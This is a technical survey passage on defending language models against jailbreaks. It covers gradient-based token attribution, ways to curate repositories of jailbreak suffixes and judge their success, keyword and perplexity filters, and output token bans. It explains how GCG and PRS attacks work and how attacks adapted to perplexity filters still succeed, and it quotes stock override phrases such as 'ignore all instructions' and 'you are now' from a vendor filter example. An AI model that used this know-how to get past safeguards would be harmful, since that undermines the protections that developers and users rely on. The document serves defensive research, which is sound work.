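An analyst can use gradients to estimate how much each token of the prompt affects the probability of a given answer, without deleting any tokens. This takes a single backward pass through the model. GCG uses these gradients to choose its next token swap, and a defender can use them to look for the tokens behind an attack.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, built such a defense on the observation that successful jailbreaks often get the model to begin with an agreement. They define an affirmation loss, which is small when the model is likely to agree:

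affirmation loss = −log P(y | x)

In this formula, x is the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model, and y is the sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The formula is GCG's loss with the same response opening for every request. Two other affirmations gave almost the same results, so the exact wording seems to matter little.

The influence of token i is the length of the gradient with respect to its embedding:

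influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖₂, with the gradient taken at xᵢ

A high value means that a small change to this embedding would have a large effect on the probability of the affirmation. The method selects the quarter of the tokens with the highest influence. It then multiplies their embeddings by a factor β between 0 and 1, which Hu and colleagues call soft removal, and lets the model answer the altered prompt. They used 0.3 for Vicuna-7B and 0.5 for LLaMA-2-7B, both open models from 2023. Deleting the tokens would correspond to β = 0, and earlier work had found that this spoils the answers to ordinary questions.

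The test used six attacks and 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests published with GCG. Two of the attacks were GCG and PAIR. Two others, AutoDAN and TAP, search for readable prompts. The remaining two were a many-shot attack, which opens with 32 invented dialogues where the assistant complies, and AIM, a hand-written role-play template. As a control, the researchers also shrank randomly chosen tokens. The table gives attack success rates from the extended version of the paper, and its last row gives the AlpacaEval win rate.

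| | Vicuna, no defense | Vicuna, highlighted tokens shrunk | Vicuna, random tokens shrunk | LLaMA-2, no defense | LLaMA-2, highlighted tokens shrunk | LLaMA-2, random tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87% | 14% | 49% | 50% | 1% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 1% | 72% | 9% | 7% | 8% |
| PAIR | 48% | 27% | 50% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| TAP | 63% | 38% | 55% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Many-shot | 66% | 0% | 29% | 8% | 0% | 4% |
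| AIM | 85% | 5% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 73.0% | 14.2% | 55.0% | 11.5% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 77.2% | 69.8% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 77.5% |

On Vicuna, the choice of tokens matters. Shrinking the highlighted tokens lowered the average success rate by almost 59 points, compared with 18 points for random tokens. The effect was smallest for PAIR and TAP, whose prompts read like ordinary prose.

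On LLaMA-2, it hardly mattered which tokens were shrunk. GCG was the only attack that often worked on this model, and shrinking a random quarter of the tokens cut its success rate from 50% to 3%. This suggests that GCG suffixes for this model are so brittle that almost any disturbance breaks them. Without the random control, the result of shrinking the highlighted tokens would have looked like evidence that the gradients had found the cause.

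On ordinary prompts, the defense lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by about 7 points on Vicuna and less than 2 on LLaMA-2. Semantic Smoothing, a rival defense that in this test summarized the prompt before the model answered it, had a slightly lower attack success rate on Vicuna (13.2%), but the win rate dropped to 30.1%. The comparison with Gradient Cuff, another rival, is less clear because the paper's text reports an average attack success rate of 24.3% on Vicuna, while the results for the six attacks average 40.8%.

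The defense is also sensitive to its settings. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 14.2% to 46.3%, while the win rate recovered to 75.1%. So the gradients may locate influential tokens, but the defender still has to weaken them a lot. When Hu and colleagues ran GCG against the defended model, GCG's success rate rose by about 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on LLaMA-2.

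For anyone collecting trigger tokens, the highlighted tokens matter more than the success rates. Hu and colleagues print a few examples. In the GCG prompts, all the highlighted tokens were in the suffix. In the TAP prompts, the method highlighted parts of the role-play and the instruction to begin with an agreement. In harmless questions, it highlighted words such as "How", "What" and "Please", along with question marks and periods.

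This follows from the design, because the method selects the top quarter of tokens in every prompt, whether or not the prompt is an attack. It ranks tokens relative to each other and sets no score above which a token counts as a trigger. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* now offers the method as a tool for examining jailbreak prompts, which is a good use for it. But if a collector ran it over a log that mixed attacks with ordinary prompts and stored every token it marked, the collection would soon be full of question words.

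The influence score also doesn't show whether a token makes the affirmation more or less likely, because the length of a gradient is never negative. A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, and deleting a token is a large one. So a high score makes a token a good candidate for a deletion test but can't replace the test. The defender also needs the model's weights to compute the score.

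### The hope of finding one decisive token

The most direct evidence on how many tokens matter comes from *Mask-GCG*, which attaches a mask value between 0 and 1 to every position in a suffix and multiplies the token's embedding by it. The search then minimizes the usual attack loss plus a penalty:

total loss = attack loss + λ × (average mask value)

The penalty pushes all the masks towards 0, and λ sets its strength. A mask stays high only if keeping the token lowers the attack loss by more than it raises the penalty. At intervals, the program removes tokens with low masks and puts them back if the loss goes up.

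About 83% of tokens counted as high-impact, meaning that their masks stayed high. The program removed an average of 7.5% of the tokens in 30-token suffixes, or about two tokens, and less than one token from 20-token suffixes. For the longer suffixes, the average attack success rate went from 81% to 78%, a difference within the margin of error. Some of the removed tokens may not have been part of the attack, because the researchers had padded the 30-token suffixes with exclamation marks and the search may have left a few in place. The most compressible example still needed 18 tokens.

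If about 25 of the 30 tokens in a suffix contribute, a collector can't extract a single token that explains the attack's success. The collector could store any of the 25, but most would probably do little in another prompt without the other 24. The study covers three open models from 2023 and only 50 harmful requests, and it used a list of refusal phrases to determine success, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The program also learned the masks while it was still searching, so a finished suffix from another log might tolerate more or fewer deletions.

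The results also suggest that relying on frequency may be misleading. Punctuation marks and function words tended to get low mask values, while words with more meaning got higher ones. Yet punctuation was among the most frequent tokens that Geiping and colleagues counted in attacks on LLaMA-2. The two studies used different searches and goals, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other, but they are what one would expect if some tokens are common in suffixes without having much effect.

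Zhao and colleagues seem to disagree, writing that replacement tests often trace a jailbreak's success to a small subset of its tokens. Both findings could be true, because a mask responds to any change in the loss, however small, while a replacement test registers an effect only when the judge's verdict flips. In an attack that succeeds by some margin, every token could lower the loss a little, while hardly any would flip the verdict if replaced alone.

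It therefore matters how tokens act in combination. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, criticize earlier methods for averaging effects over all tokens and for choosing every change at once, which ignores how the changes affect each other. Their method, LOCA, compares a successful jailbreak with the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses. For each token position, it estimates which feature of the model's internal state, if copied from the refused version, would do most to restore the refusal. It makes that one change, recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

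On a Llama model, LOCA needed six such changes on average to make the model refuse, while the earlier methods generally failed even after 20. The resulting explanation is short, but it still has several parts and applies to only one jailbreak. The tokens involved also depend on the layer. In the early layers, the most important changes were to the user's own text. In later layers, LOCA relied almost entirely on punctuation and on the formatting tokens that the chat software adds to every prompt. Collecting the most important tokens from the later layers would therefore include tokens that also appear in harmless prompts.

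*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) also suggests that successful attacks draw on more of the prompt. The paper traces which token positions influence the model's first output token. In its example of a failed attack, the influence came mostly from the added suffix, while in the successful one it came from a wider and more coherent set of positions. A few examples can't establish a general rule, but these don't support searching for one decisive token.

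One can also measure the combined effect of a group of tokens. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* does this for attention heads, the small units inside a model that pass information between positions. A head's output is a sum of contributions from individual tokens, so the researchers could total the contributions from the attack template and from the harmful request separately. The template strongly suppressed one set of heads and strongly activated another, which continued to register the request as harmful. A single importance score for each token would hide these opposite effects.

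## How is a repository of triggers built and kept up to date?

An attack's effect usually comes from many tokens together, so a repository that kept only the tokens once thought important would be hard to correct. It is safer to store whole prompts, along with the search settings and the model's answers. A collector can then derive a token list from these records and update it when a better judge or attribution method becomes available.

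### Which runs to log

A log should include failed attempts for comparison and say how each attack came about. In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, each model faced both random combinations and 500 combinations guided by experts (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). On Grok 4.5, 385 of the guided combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of the guided combinations were universal jailbreaks.

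Guided attacks therefore fill a repository much faster than random ones, with a success rate of 77% compared with 6% on Grok 4.5. But they reflect what the experts expected to work. If the experts favored a certain role-play opening, its words would appear most often in any count. Random attacks are better for estimating which pieces matter.

### Candidates that the search discards

GCG tries many suffixes but returns only the one with the lowest loss. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) examined the suffixes that GCG discards. They sampled 256 candidates at each of 500 steps (1,000 for Llama-2-7B-Chat). For 30 AdvBench requests, they tried every candidate on the target model and judged the answers.

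| Target model | Suffixes kept | Requests answered unsafely | Successful suffixes per such request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Lowest loss only | 20% | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | All candidates | 77% | 12,321 |
| Vicuna-7B | Lowest loss only | 93% | 1 |
| Vicuna-7B | All candidates | 100% | 46,205 |

On Vicuna, more than a third of the 128,000 candidates per request worked. Both models date from 2023, so these numbers are weak evidence about current models. The search overlooks so many successes for a reason that isn't specific to these two models. GCG's loss covers the whole compliant opening, but whether the model goes on to comply depends mostly on the first token.

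In an invented example, the compliant opening has six tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 20% and the other five 99% each, so the loss is 1.66. With suffix B, every token has a probability of 70%, and the loss is 2.14. GCG selects A because its loss is lower. But a model that always picks the most probable token may well start with a refusal under A, while under B it will start with the compliant token. Liao and Sun found the same pattern as in A in low-loss suffixes that failed.

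Keeping all candidates adds work because GCG only computes their losses, and judging whether they succeed requires generating answers. On Llama-2, this could mean 256,000 answers per request. Liao and Sun also tried a version that needs less compute, optimizing one suffix on 25 requests together and saving only the best candidate at each step. It still gave an average of 129 successful suffixes per request on Llama-2 and 83 on Vicuna.

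In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) describe a much smaller corpus of 1,686 suffixes, which they took from data released by Ben-Tov and colleagues. The data label each suffix as the starting string, an intermediate checkpoint or the final result of a GCG run, and include the model's answer and an automated harmfulness score. Rajput and Subramanyam removed duplicates and the starting strings, which are fixed placeholders. Of the remaining suffixes, 1,274 came from attacks on Gemma-2-2B, 299 from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 113 from Llama-3.1-8B.

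They deliberately kept the intermediate checkpoints because the final suffixes alone would cover only the endpoints that GCG happens to reach. The checkpoints cover the region around those endpoints, and many of the checkpoints also work. Without them, the corpus would also have been too small to train a model.

The paper calls the suffixes successful but describes no minimum score for including one, so some of them may rarely work. Three quarters of the 1,686 suffixes come from one small model, Gemma 2, so token counts over the whole corpus would mostly describe that model. Counting separately for each model avoids this.

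Rajput and Subramanyam also tested the stored suffixes directly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They drew 100 suffixes at random for each of 100 requests, and at least one suffix worked for 32 of the requests. The suffixes transferred better than many earlier results would suggest, but the test took 10,000 attempts, of which as few as 32 may have succeeded.

### Judge error

The judge that takes the least compute is a list of refusal phrases like the one Zou and colleagues used. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) counts an answer as a jailbreak only if it contains none of 30 such phrases and has at least ten characters. This kind of judge can accept useless answers and reject a harmful one that begins with an apology.

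Helm and colleagues compared the phrase judge with GPT-4o-mini, which they asked whether each answer gave substantive help with the harmful request. Across 38,947 answers from 79 models, the phrase judge classified 51.3% as successful attacks and GPT-4o-mini classified 22.6%. If GPT-4o-mini was always right, at least 56% of the phrase judge's successes were false. The real share may be lower, because about a tenth of the prompts in the full set were harmless controls, and the phrase judge counts any ordinary answer to those as a success.

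The two judges mostly agreed on which models were more vulnerable, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is reassuring for someone comparing models, but a repository stores individual attempts, and each attempt wrongly judged successful adds its tokens to the collection.

One remedy is to require two judges to agree. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of real jailbreaks and 10% of failed attempts, and a log of 1,000 attempts contains 50 real jailbreaks. One judge would accept 45 real jailbreaks and 95 failures. Two judges whose errors are independent would both accept about 40 real jailbreaks and 10 failures, so failures would fall from about two thirds of the accepted attempts to a fifth.

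In practice, different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Liao and Sun combined a phrase list with Beaver-Cost, a model that scores how harmful an answer is and reportedly agrees with people 95% of the time. But in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that Beaver-Cost often counted answers as successful attacks when they neither refused nor contained anything harmful, a mistake that a phrase list also makes.

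Kumar and colleagues filtered the collected attacks on Llama-2 with a stricter classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. This reduced the number of request-suffix pairs by 24%, from 6,636,586 to 5,050,116. Some of the removed pairs may have been real successes, because the stricter classifier also makes mistakes.

In one of their examples of a false success, the model ignored the harmful request and explained the suffix as if it were pattern-matching code. A collector who trusted the first judge would have stored those code fragments as triggers, although they had only distracted the model. When Geiping and colleagues counted the tokens in attacks on LLaMA-2, code fragments were among the most frequent, so this kind of error could make an existing pattern look stronger than it is.

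Model-based judges also give conflicting results. Rajput and Subramanyam report that one attack on Llama-2-13B had a success rate of 28% according to one judge and 65% according to another. They also had four people rate 20 answers from a rival attack, all of which an automatic judge had counted as successes. The answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 for harmfulness and 3.6 for relevance, so a "success" label can cover answers of very different quality.

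### Near-duplicates

Any two candidates from the same GCG step differ in at most two places, but a program that removes only exact duplicates would keep them all. A program can instead group them by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another.

Liao and Sun instead divided the successful suffixes for each request into 100 equal loss intervals and sampled 200 suffixes across them. Kumar and colleagues report that this left 58,111 pairs for Llama-2, less than 1% of the total. They kept all the successes because a sample can miss rare ones.

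A repository can support both detector training and token counting if it keeps every successful suffix and records the run and step that produced it, along with its group of near-copies. Researchers can then train a detector on the whole set and count tokens using one suffix from each run.

### What to record

The record below is invented. It leaves out the attack text and the answer, which belong in a separate file with restricted access.

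| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack text and token numbers | Withheld |
| Attack family | GCG suffix, optimized on one request |
| Origin | Run 212, step 340 of 500, random seed 3 |
| Near-duplicate group | G-188 (14 members) |
| Request | No. 93, category: fraud |
| Target model and version | Example-8B-Chat, version 2.1 |
| Settings | No system prompt, temperature 1.0, at most 512 tokens |
| Date | September 14, 2026 |
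| Answer | Withheld |
| Judge scores | Phrase list: success; model judge A: 0.81; model judge B: 0.34 |
| Human verdict | Partial success |
| Attack repeated | Unsafe in 4 of 5 attempts |
| Request without the attack | Unsafe in 0 of 5 attempts |
| Retest | November 2, 2026, version 2.2: unsafe in 0 of 5 attempts |

The record needs the text as well as the token numbers, because other tokenizers will split the text differently. Rajput and Subramanyam re-encoded their whole corpus with Llama-2's tokenizer, although none of the suffixes came from attacks on Llama-2. This gave them a common vocabulary, but it may have split single Gemma tokens into several.

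An attack that succeeds under one set of generation settings may fail under another. Liao and Sun had the model choose the most probable token each time and stopped after 100 tokens, while Helm and colleagues sampled at random (temperature 1.0) and allowed 512. If the repository stores each judge's score separately, a later user can apply a stricter standard without running the attack again.

If an attack takes several messages, the entry has to contain the whole conversation. Helm and colleagues used only the last message of each attack in a multi-turn benchmark and acknowledged that this may lose part of what made the attack work.

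### A worked case of curation: TaeBench

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how they cleaned up a large collection of attacks. The attacks are toxic comments that programs altered until a toxicity classifier labeled them harmless. Although they don't get a language model to answer anything, as jailbreaks do, they raise a similar problem of false successes. In one example, a program replaced an insult with praise, so the classifier was right to call the comment harmless.

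The researchers ran 25 attack recipes against three classifiers, starting from Wikipedia discussion comments and tweets. They then filtered the results in four steps and had people check a random sample of 200 examples from each stage.

| Stage | Examples left | Toxic, by human check | Natural-sounding, by human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After removing exact duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
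| After a grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After a naturalness filter | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| After a toxicity filter | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The last step did the most to remove false successes, but roughly 104,000 of the 137,000 examples it removed were probably valid. By the paper's percentages, about 353,000 examples were toxic before this step and about 249,000 afterwards. The filter kept an example only if a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted Mistral model both labeled it toxic, and the Mistral model was only 76% accurate. Requiring agreement makes a collection purer, but it also removes valid entries, and unusual attacks may be the most likely to be discarded.

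A jailbreak repository could copy the sequence of filters and the human checks, but it should leave out the grammar and naturalness filters, which would remove nearly every GCG suffix.

### Attacks from real users

People come up with attacks that a token search would not find, so a repository should include some attacks from real users. The Tensor Trust game is one source, and researchers have also gathered "Do Anything Now" prompts that circulate in public. Kumar and colleagues note that researchers often expand hand-written attacks into larger sets, and they cite WildTeaming (2024), which started from jailbreaks found in the wild.

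Such collections usually lack much of the information listed in the record above. A prompt copied from a forum may come without the model version, the model's answer or the failed drafts that preceded the prompt. The collector can fill some of the gaps by rerunning the prompt with and without the attack, but the results apply to today's model rather than the one the user attacked. Chat logs can also contain personal details, which the collector should remove before storing the logs.

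### Splitting the data for training and testing

Anyone who trains a detector on the repository has to set some of it aside for testing. A random split is a poor choice, as it is for token counts, because it puts near-copies in both the training and test sets.

Liao and Sun tested on 100 requests that did not appear in their training data, and Rajput and Subramanyam also kept their test requests separate. Both teams wanted to know whether an attack works on new requests, so this split suits their purpose. A detector has to deal with new attacks, so its test set should contain whole attack families that are missing from the training set. For example, developers could train it on GCG suffixes and role-play templates and test it on PAIR prompts. Repeating this with a different family held out each time would show which kinds of attack the detector can't recognize without examples.

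Each group of near-duplicates should stay on one side of the train-test split, even within a family. A prompt that combines two families of attack, such as a role-play prompt with a GCG suffix, should stay out of the training set if either family is held out.

### Keeping it current

Rajput and Subramanyam expect successful suffixes to change as developers alter their safety training, so collectors will have to gather new ones periodically. Collectors also need to retest old entries, but a failed retest is no reason to delete an entry, because an attack that fails on one model may still work on another. A newer version of a model isn't always safer, either. Liao and Sun reported that suffixes from the generator they trained had a success rate of 90% on one version of GPT-3.5 and 99% on the next.

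Retesting a small repository is affordable. Helm and colleagues paid about $1,000 for roughly 1.5 million calls to commercial services. At that price, trying all 1,686 SALSA suffixes on 100 requests each would cost a little over $110 per model, though more if the model is expensive. Kumar and colleagues collected millions of pairs, so retesting their collection would require sampling.

Helm and colleagues also propose a way to decide which models to examine first. They send a new model a few prompts and compare its answers with those of models they have already tested. They combine this comparison with the success rate on those prompts to predict the rate on the full set. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, the method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, where guessing would give about 0.25. It predicts only a model's overall vulnerability, so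 a collector can't use it to find out which stored attacks still work.

### Ranking the entries

Success rate alone is a poor guide to which entries deserve attention, because it ignores what an attacker gains. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a draft framework for rating jailbreaks. According to Kumari, it is meant to give developers a common way to measure how serious attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards are. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3:

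| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Takes large sums, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

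The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. A zero means that the jailbreak should be handled under ordinary policies and security ratings, not that it is harmless.

By this standard, most entries in the collections described above would probably rank low. A suffix that works on every request to Vicuna gives an attacker only what other unguarded models already offer. An attack that gets a leading model to find software vulnerabilities could rank high even if it often fails.

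The baseline for capability gain also changes as models and tools improve, so a repository should date each rating and revise it periodically. It would make sense to rate each technique or group of near-copies instead of every string. Anthropic had published its own draft in July 2026, which Tom's Hardware calls strikingly similar to the Forum's. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on its framework before then.

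### Sharing and its risks

A shared repository would save developers from finding the same attacks separately, but attackers could use it too. The SALSA corpus is an example. Ben-Tov and colleagues released their suffixes as research data, and Rajput and Subramanyam used them to train a generator of new suffixes. On GPT-4o, the new suffixes succeeded on 45% of requests, compared with 32% for the stored ones. So removing the most effective attacks from a public release may not be enough, since the remaining examples can help someone produce others.

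Both groups that built generators chose to restrict access. Rajput and Subramanyam plan a controlled release for academic research, and Kumar and colleagues require applicants to state their affiliation and intended use. Kumar and colleagues consider the added risk low because the GCG code and an earlier generator were already public. That argument is reasonable for gibberish suffixes against old open models, but much weaker for a collection of unpatched attacks on current commercial models.

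Some sharing arrangements already exist. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published an update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities in February 2026. MLCommons invited outsiders to contribute attacks to its jailbreak benchmark, which keeps datasets, configurations and run logs for audits. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that independent researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, although the companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

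A repository could publish records like the invented one above and give the attack text only to vetted defenders. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of each attack, which is a short code computed from the text. Others could then check whether a string they received matches a listed attack, without the list revealing the attack text. This would identify only exact copies, because changing a single character produces a different hash.

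## How does a token filter work, and what harmless text does it block?

A token filter compares each prompt with a list of tokens, phrases or patterns and acts on a match. Unlike a hash, it can match part of an attack. The attacks it catches and the harmless prompts it blocks both depend on what counts as a match.

### Matching numbers, strings and patterns

Comparing token numbers takes almost no extra computation, because the software already converts every prompt into numbers. But a word doesn't always get the same number. Many tokenizers give a word different tokens depending on whether it starts the text, follows a space or is capitalized, and neighboring characters can change where the word splits.

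Even a fixed string can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer always splits into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the string. Models still largely understand text split in ways they weren't trained on, and the paper shows that an unusual split can weaken a model's refusals.

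The provider's tokenizer splits the words typed into a chat window, but someone who can send token numbers directly to a model can choose a split that a list of token numbers would miss. A list of strings is stronger because the filter can first turn the tokens back into text, and every split of "penguin" gives the same seven letters. The same list also works for models with different vocabularies.

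Strings also vary, so filters usually normalize them by converting both the list and the prompt to a standard form, such as lower-case letters with single spaces. Google Cloud's *Creating a regular custom dictionary detector* describes keyword matching that ignores case. *Content filters in Guardrails*, from the software company Cloudera, describes a setting that lets users choose whether to ignore case for each keyword.

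A filter also needs a rule for whether a banned phrase matches inside longer words. In Google Cloud's chatbot builder it does by default, though customers can switch to whole-word matching, according to the *GenerativeSettings* reference page. The ONION experiments used "mn" and "cf" as backdoor triggers. A filter that matched these inside longer words would block "autumn", "column" and the surname Macfarlane. Whole-word matching avoids this, but it would miss many tokens from GCG suffixes, which are often word fragments joined to other fragments.

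A regular expression is a pattern that describes many strings at once, such as "ten or more punctuation marks in a row". It can match strings that nobody has logged yet, but this example would also match the harmless row of dashes under a table heading. Some regular-expression software becomes extremely slow on certain texts, which an attacker could use to stall a service. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, avoids this in its *Regex Prompt Guard Policy* by using a matching method whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

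### What to do about a match

The simplest response to a match is to refuse. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replaces the blocked text with a preset message. Microsoft's Foundry service returns an error if the match is in the prompt, so a user with a harmless request gets no answer. If the match is in the model's answer, Foundry cuts the answer off at that point, and the user loses the rest.

A filter can also delete or mask the matching text and pass on the rest. Cloudera's product, for example, can replace a keyword with asterisks. Masking a word does little damage to a movie review, but removing a bracket from a computer program can stop it from running, and the model then responds to the altered program instead of the one the user sent.

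A defender could also weaken listed tokens instead of deleting them, as Token Highlighter does with the tokens it selects. This requires access to the model's internals, so customers who rent a model from a cloud provider usually can't do it themselves.

The remaining option is to send the prompt to a slower and more accurate check. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety lets the customer decide whether a match ends the analysis or the classifiers also examine the text. Google Cloud suggests using a second, inexpensive Gemini model to judge prompts and answers, which adds cost and delay. This option suits a list of mined trigger tokens best, because a false alarm then causes a short delay instead of a refusal.

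### Word filters from the large cloud providers

Existing products can use a list of trigger tokens as a blocklist. The limits for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, come from two AWS pages, *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* and *GuardrailWordConfig*. Both pages document AWS's European cloud, and AWS warns that features can vary by region.

| Product | Possible entries | Maximum size | Text it checks |
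|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | Exact words or phrases of up to three words | 10,000 entries of up to 100 characters | Prompts, answers or both |
| Foundry (Microsoft) | Exact text or regular expressions | 10,000 entries per list, up to 1,000 characters each | Prompts, answers or both |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | Words or phrases | 10,000 entries across all lists, up to 128 characters each | Any text the customer submits |

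AWS also maintains a list of profanities that customers can turn on, and Microsoft offers one for English. According to Google Cloud's *Agent settings*, a banned phrase in either the prompt or the answer makes the generation fail in Google's chatbot builder, and the list of banned phrases slows down every query.

These filters have room for a short list of glitch tokens or stock phrases, but not for a large collection of suffixes. For an average request to Vicuna, Liao and Sun's search produced more than four times as many successful suffixes as any list in the table can hold. Many suffixes are also longer than Bedrock's three-word limit, so the customer would have to list pieces of them, which are more likely to appear in harmless text.

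The providers' documentation suggests that they have other uses in mind. AWS mentions profanity and the names of competitors and products. Cloudera's example keywords are closer to a trigger list and include "ignore all instructions", "you are now", "jailbreak" and "act as". Filtering "act as" would block a student's question about which proteins act as enzymes.

### Filtering by perplexity

A perplexity filter needs no list of tokens because it blocks any text that is too improbable. ONION used perplexity to find individual odd words, but a filter can also apply it to a whole prompt or to a short window that moves along the prompt. The window helps because a short gibberish suffix may barely raise the average perplexity of a long, ordinary prompt.

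The defender sets the threshold by measuring the perplexity of a large sample of harmless text and picking a value that only a small share of the sample exceeds. That share is the expected false positive rate if real users write the same kind of text as the sample.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a filter that computes perplexity from word statistics instead of a neural network. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens, or bigram, occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and program code. The filter then uses these counts:

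P(token | previous token) = (count of the pair) / (count of the previous token)

It turns these probabilities into a perplexity as ONION does, but averages over the pairs in a short window. It also adds one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero. The window has eight tokens, which form seven pairs. The perplexity threshold is 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of held-out real text, for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

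In an invented example, each of the seven pairs in a window has a probability of one in 1,000, so the perplexity is 1,000. If three of the pairs instead have a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to about 19,000 and the text still passes. With four such pairs, it rises to about 52,000 and the filter rejects the prompt. The filter therefore blocks a run of gibberish but not a single strange word.

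The filter only looks up counts in a table, so it runs without a graphics processor and gives the same score whichever model it protects. A defender can also see exactly which unusual pairs raised the score, which explains each block and provides candidates for the trigger repository.

### Attacks adapted to the perplexity filter

The n-gram filter stopped almost all of the ordinary GCG attacks and almost all of the PRS attacks, which place the request in a fixed template and find a suffix by random search. It had little effect on PAIR and other attacks that produce readable text, as one would expect from a filter that measures only how common the wording is.

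That comparison assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the filter. Boreiko and colleagues therefore changed each attack so that its search kept only candidates that passed the filter. They tested five attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, and gave every model a safety instruction written for Llama 2. One of the attacks, BEAST, builds a suffix from tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

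| Attack | Average success, no filter | Average success, adapted to filter | Llama-2-7B, no filter | Llama-2-7B, adapted to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% | 82% | 63% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The adapted gibberish attacks succeeded less often than before, but still more often than the attacks designed to be readable. The average success rate of PRS fell by only seven percentage points. Testing a perplexity filter on old GCG suffixes, which almost never succeed against it, is therefore a poor way to judge how it would do against an attacker who prepares for it.

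The differences between the weaker attacks are less certain. When two of the researchers labeled 2,000 answers by hand, they found that the automatic judge had missed 18% of the real jailbreaks and counted 4% of the failures as successes. Such errors could easily account for a change of two or three points. The models are also small and old by current standards. The most important result here is that the filter did little to reduce the success of PRS.

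A stricter threshold stops more attacks. When the filter let only 95% of real text pass, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B in a test with 50 requests. But this filter would reject one harmless text in 20.

In another test with 50 requests, replacing the word counts with the target model's own perplexity didn't make the filter more effective. Adapted PRS succeeded on 62% of the requests with either kind of filter, compared with 90% without one. Getting past the model-based filter took about 4.5 times as much computation as getting past the word-count filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this extra computation creates a false sense of security. The difference is small for an attacker who needs one working prompt, because the typical attack took about 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or roughly 40 minutes on a processor that performs 10^14 operations per second.

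The bigram counts also show that the number of odd token pairs depends on the target model. In unadapted PRS attacks on Llama-2-7B, 53.4% of the token pairs never occurred in the reference text, compared with 0.5% in adapted attacks. In unadapted attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was only 3.6%. The researchers suspect that Meta had trained the newer model to resist gibberish, so the search had to find more natural text. A filter that blocks pairs absent from the reference text might therefore have worked well against unadapted attacks on the older model, but it would have matched far fewer pairs in attacks on the newer one.

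### Banning tokens in the answer

A defender can also apply a list to the model's output, to prevent the model from producing the listed tokens. Before picking each token, the software sets the probabilities of the banned tokens to zero and rescales the others. No user instruction can change this, because it happens after the model has processed the prompt.

Lu and Lam (2024), in *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*, tested this on a small model deliberately trained to use obscene language. They took a public list of 254 toxic words, which Llama 3.1's tokenizer split into 404 tokens, and banned every token. The model then continued ordinary conversations, and GPT-4 rated the toxicity of its replies from 0 to 1.

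The average toxicity fell from 0.89 to 0.13 with the full list of banned tokens, but only to 0.48 with half the list and 0.66 with a quarter of it. The full list covered 72% of the toxic words that the model had been using. Lu and Lam suggest that a defender could build the list from toxic output observed from the model, which is much like collecting triggers from attack logs.

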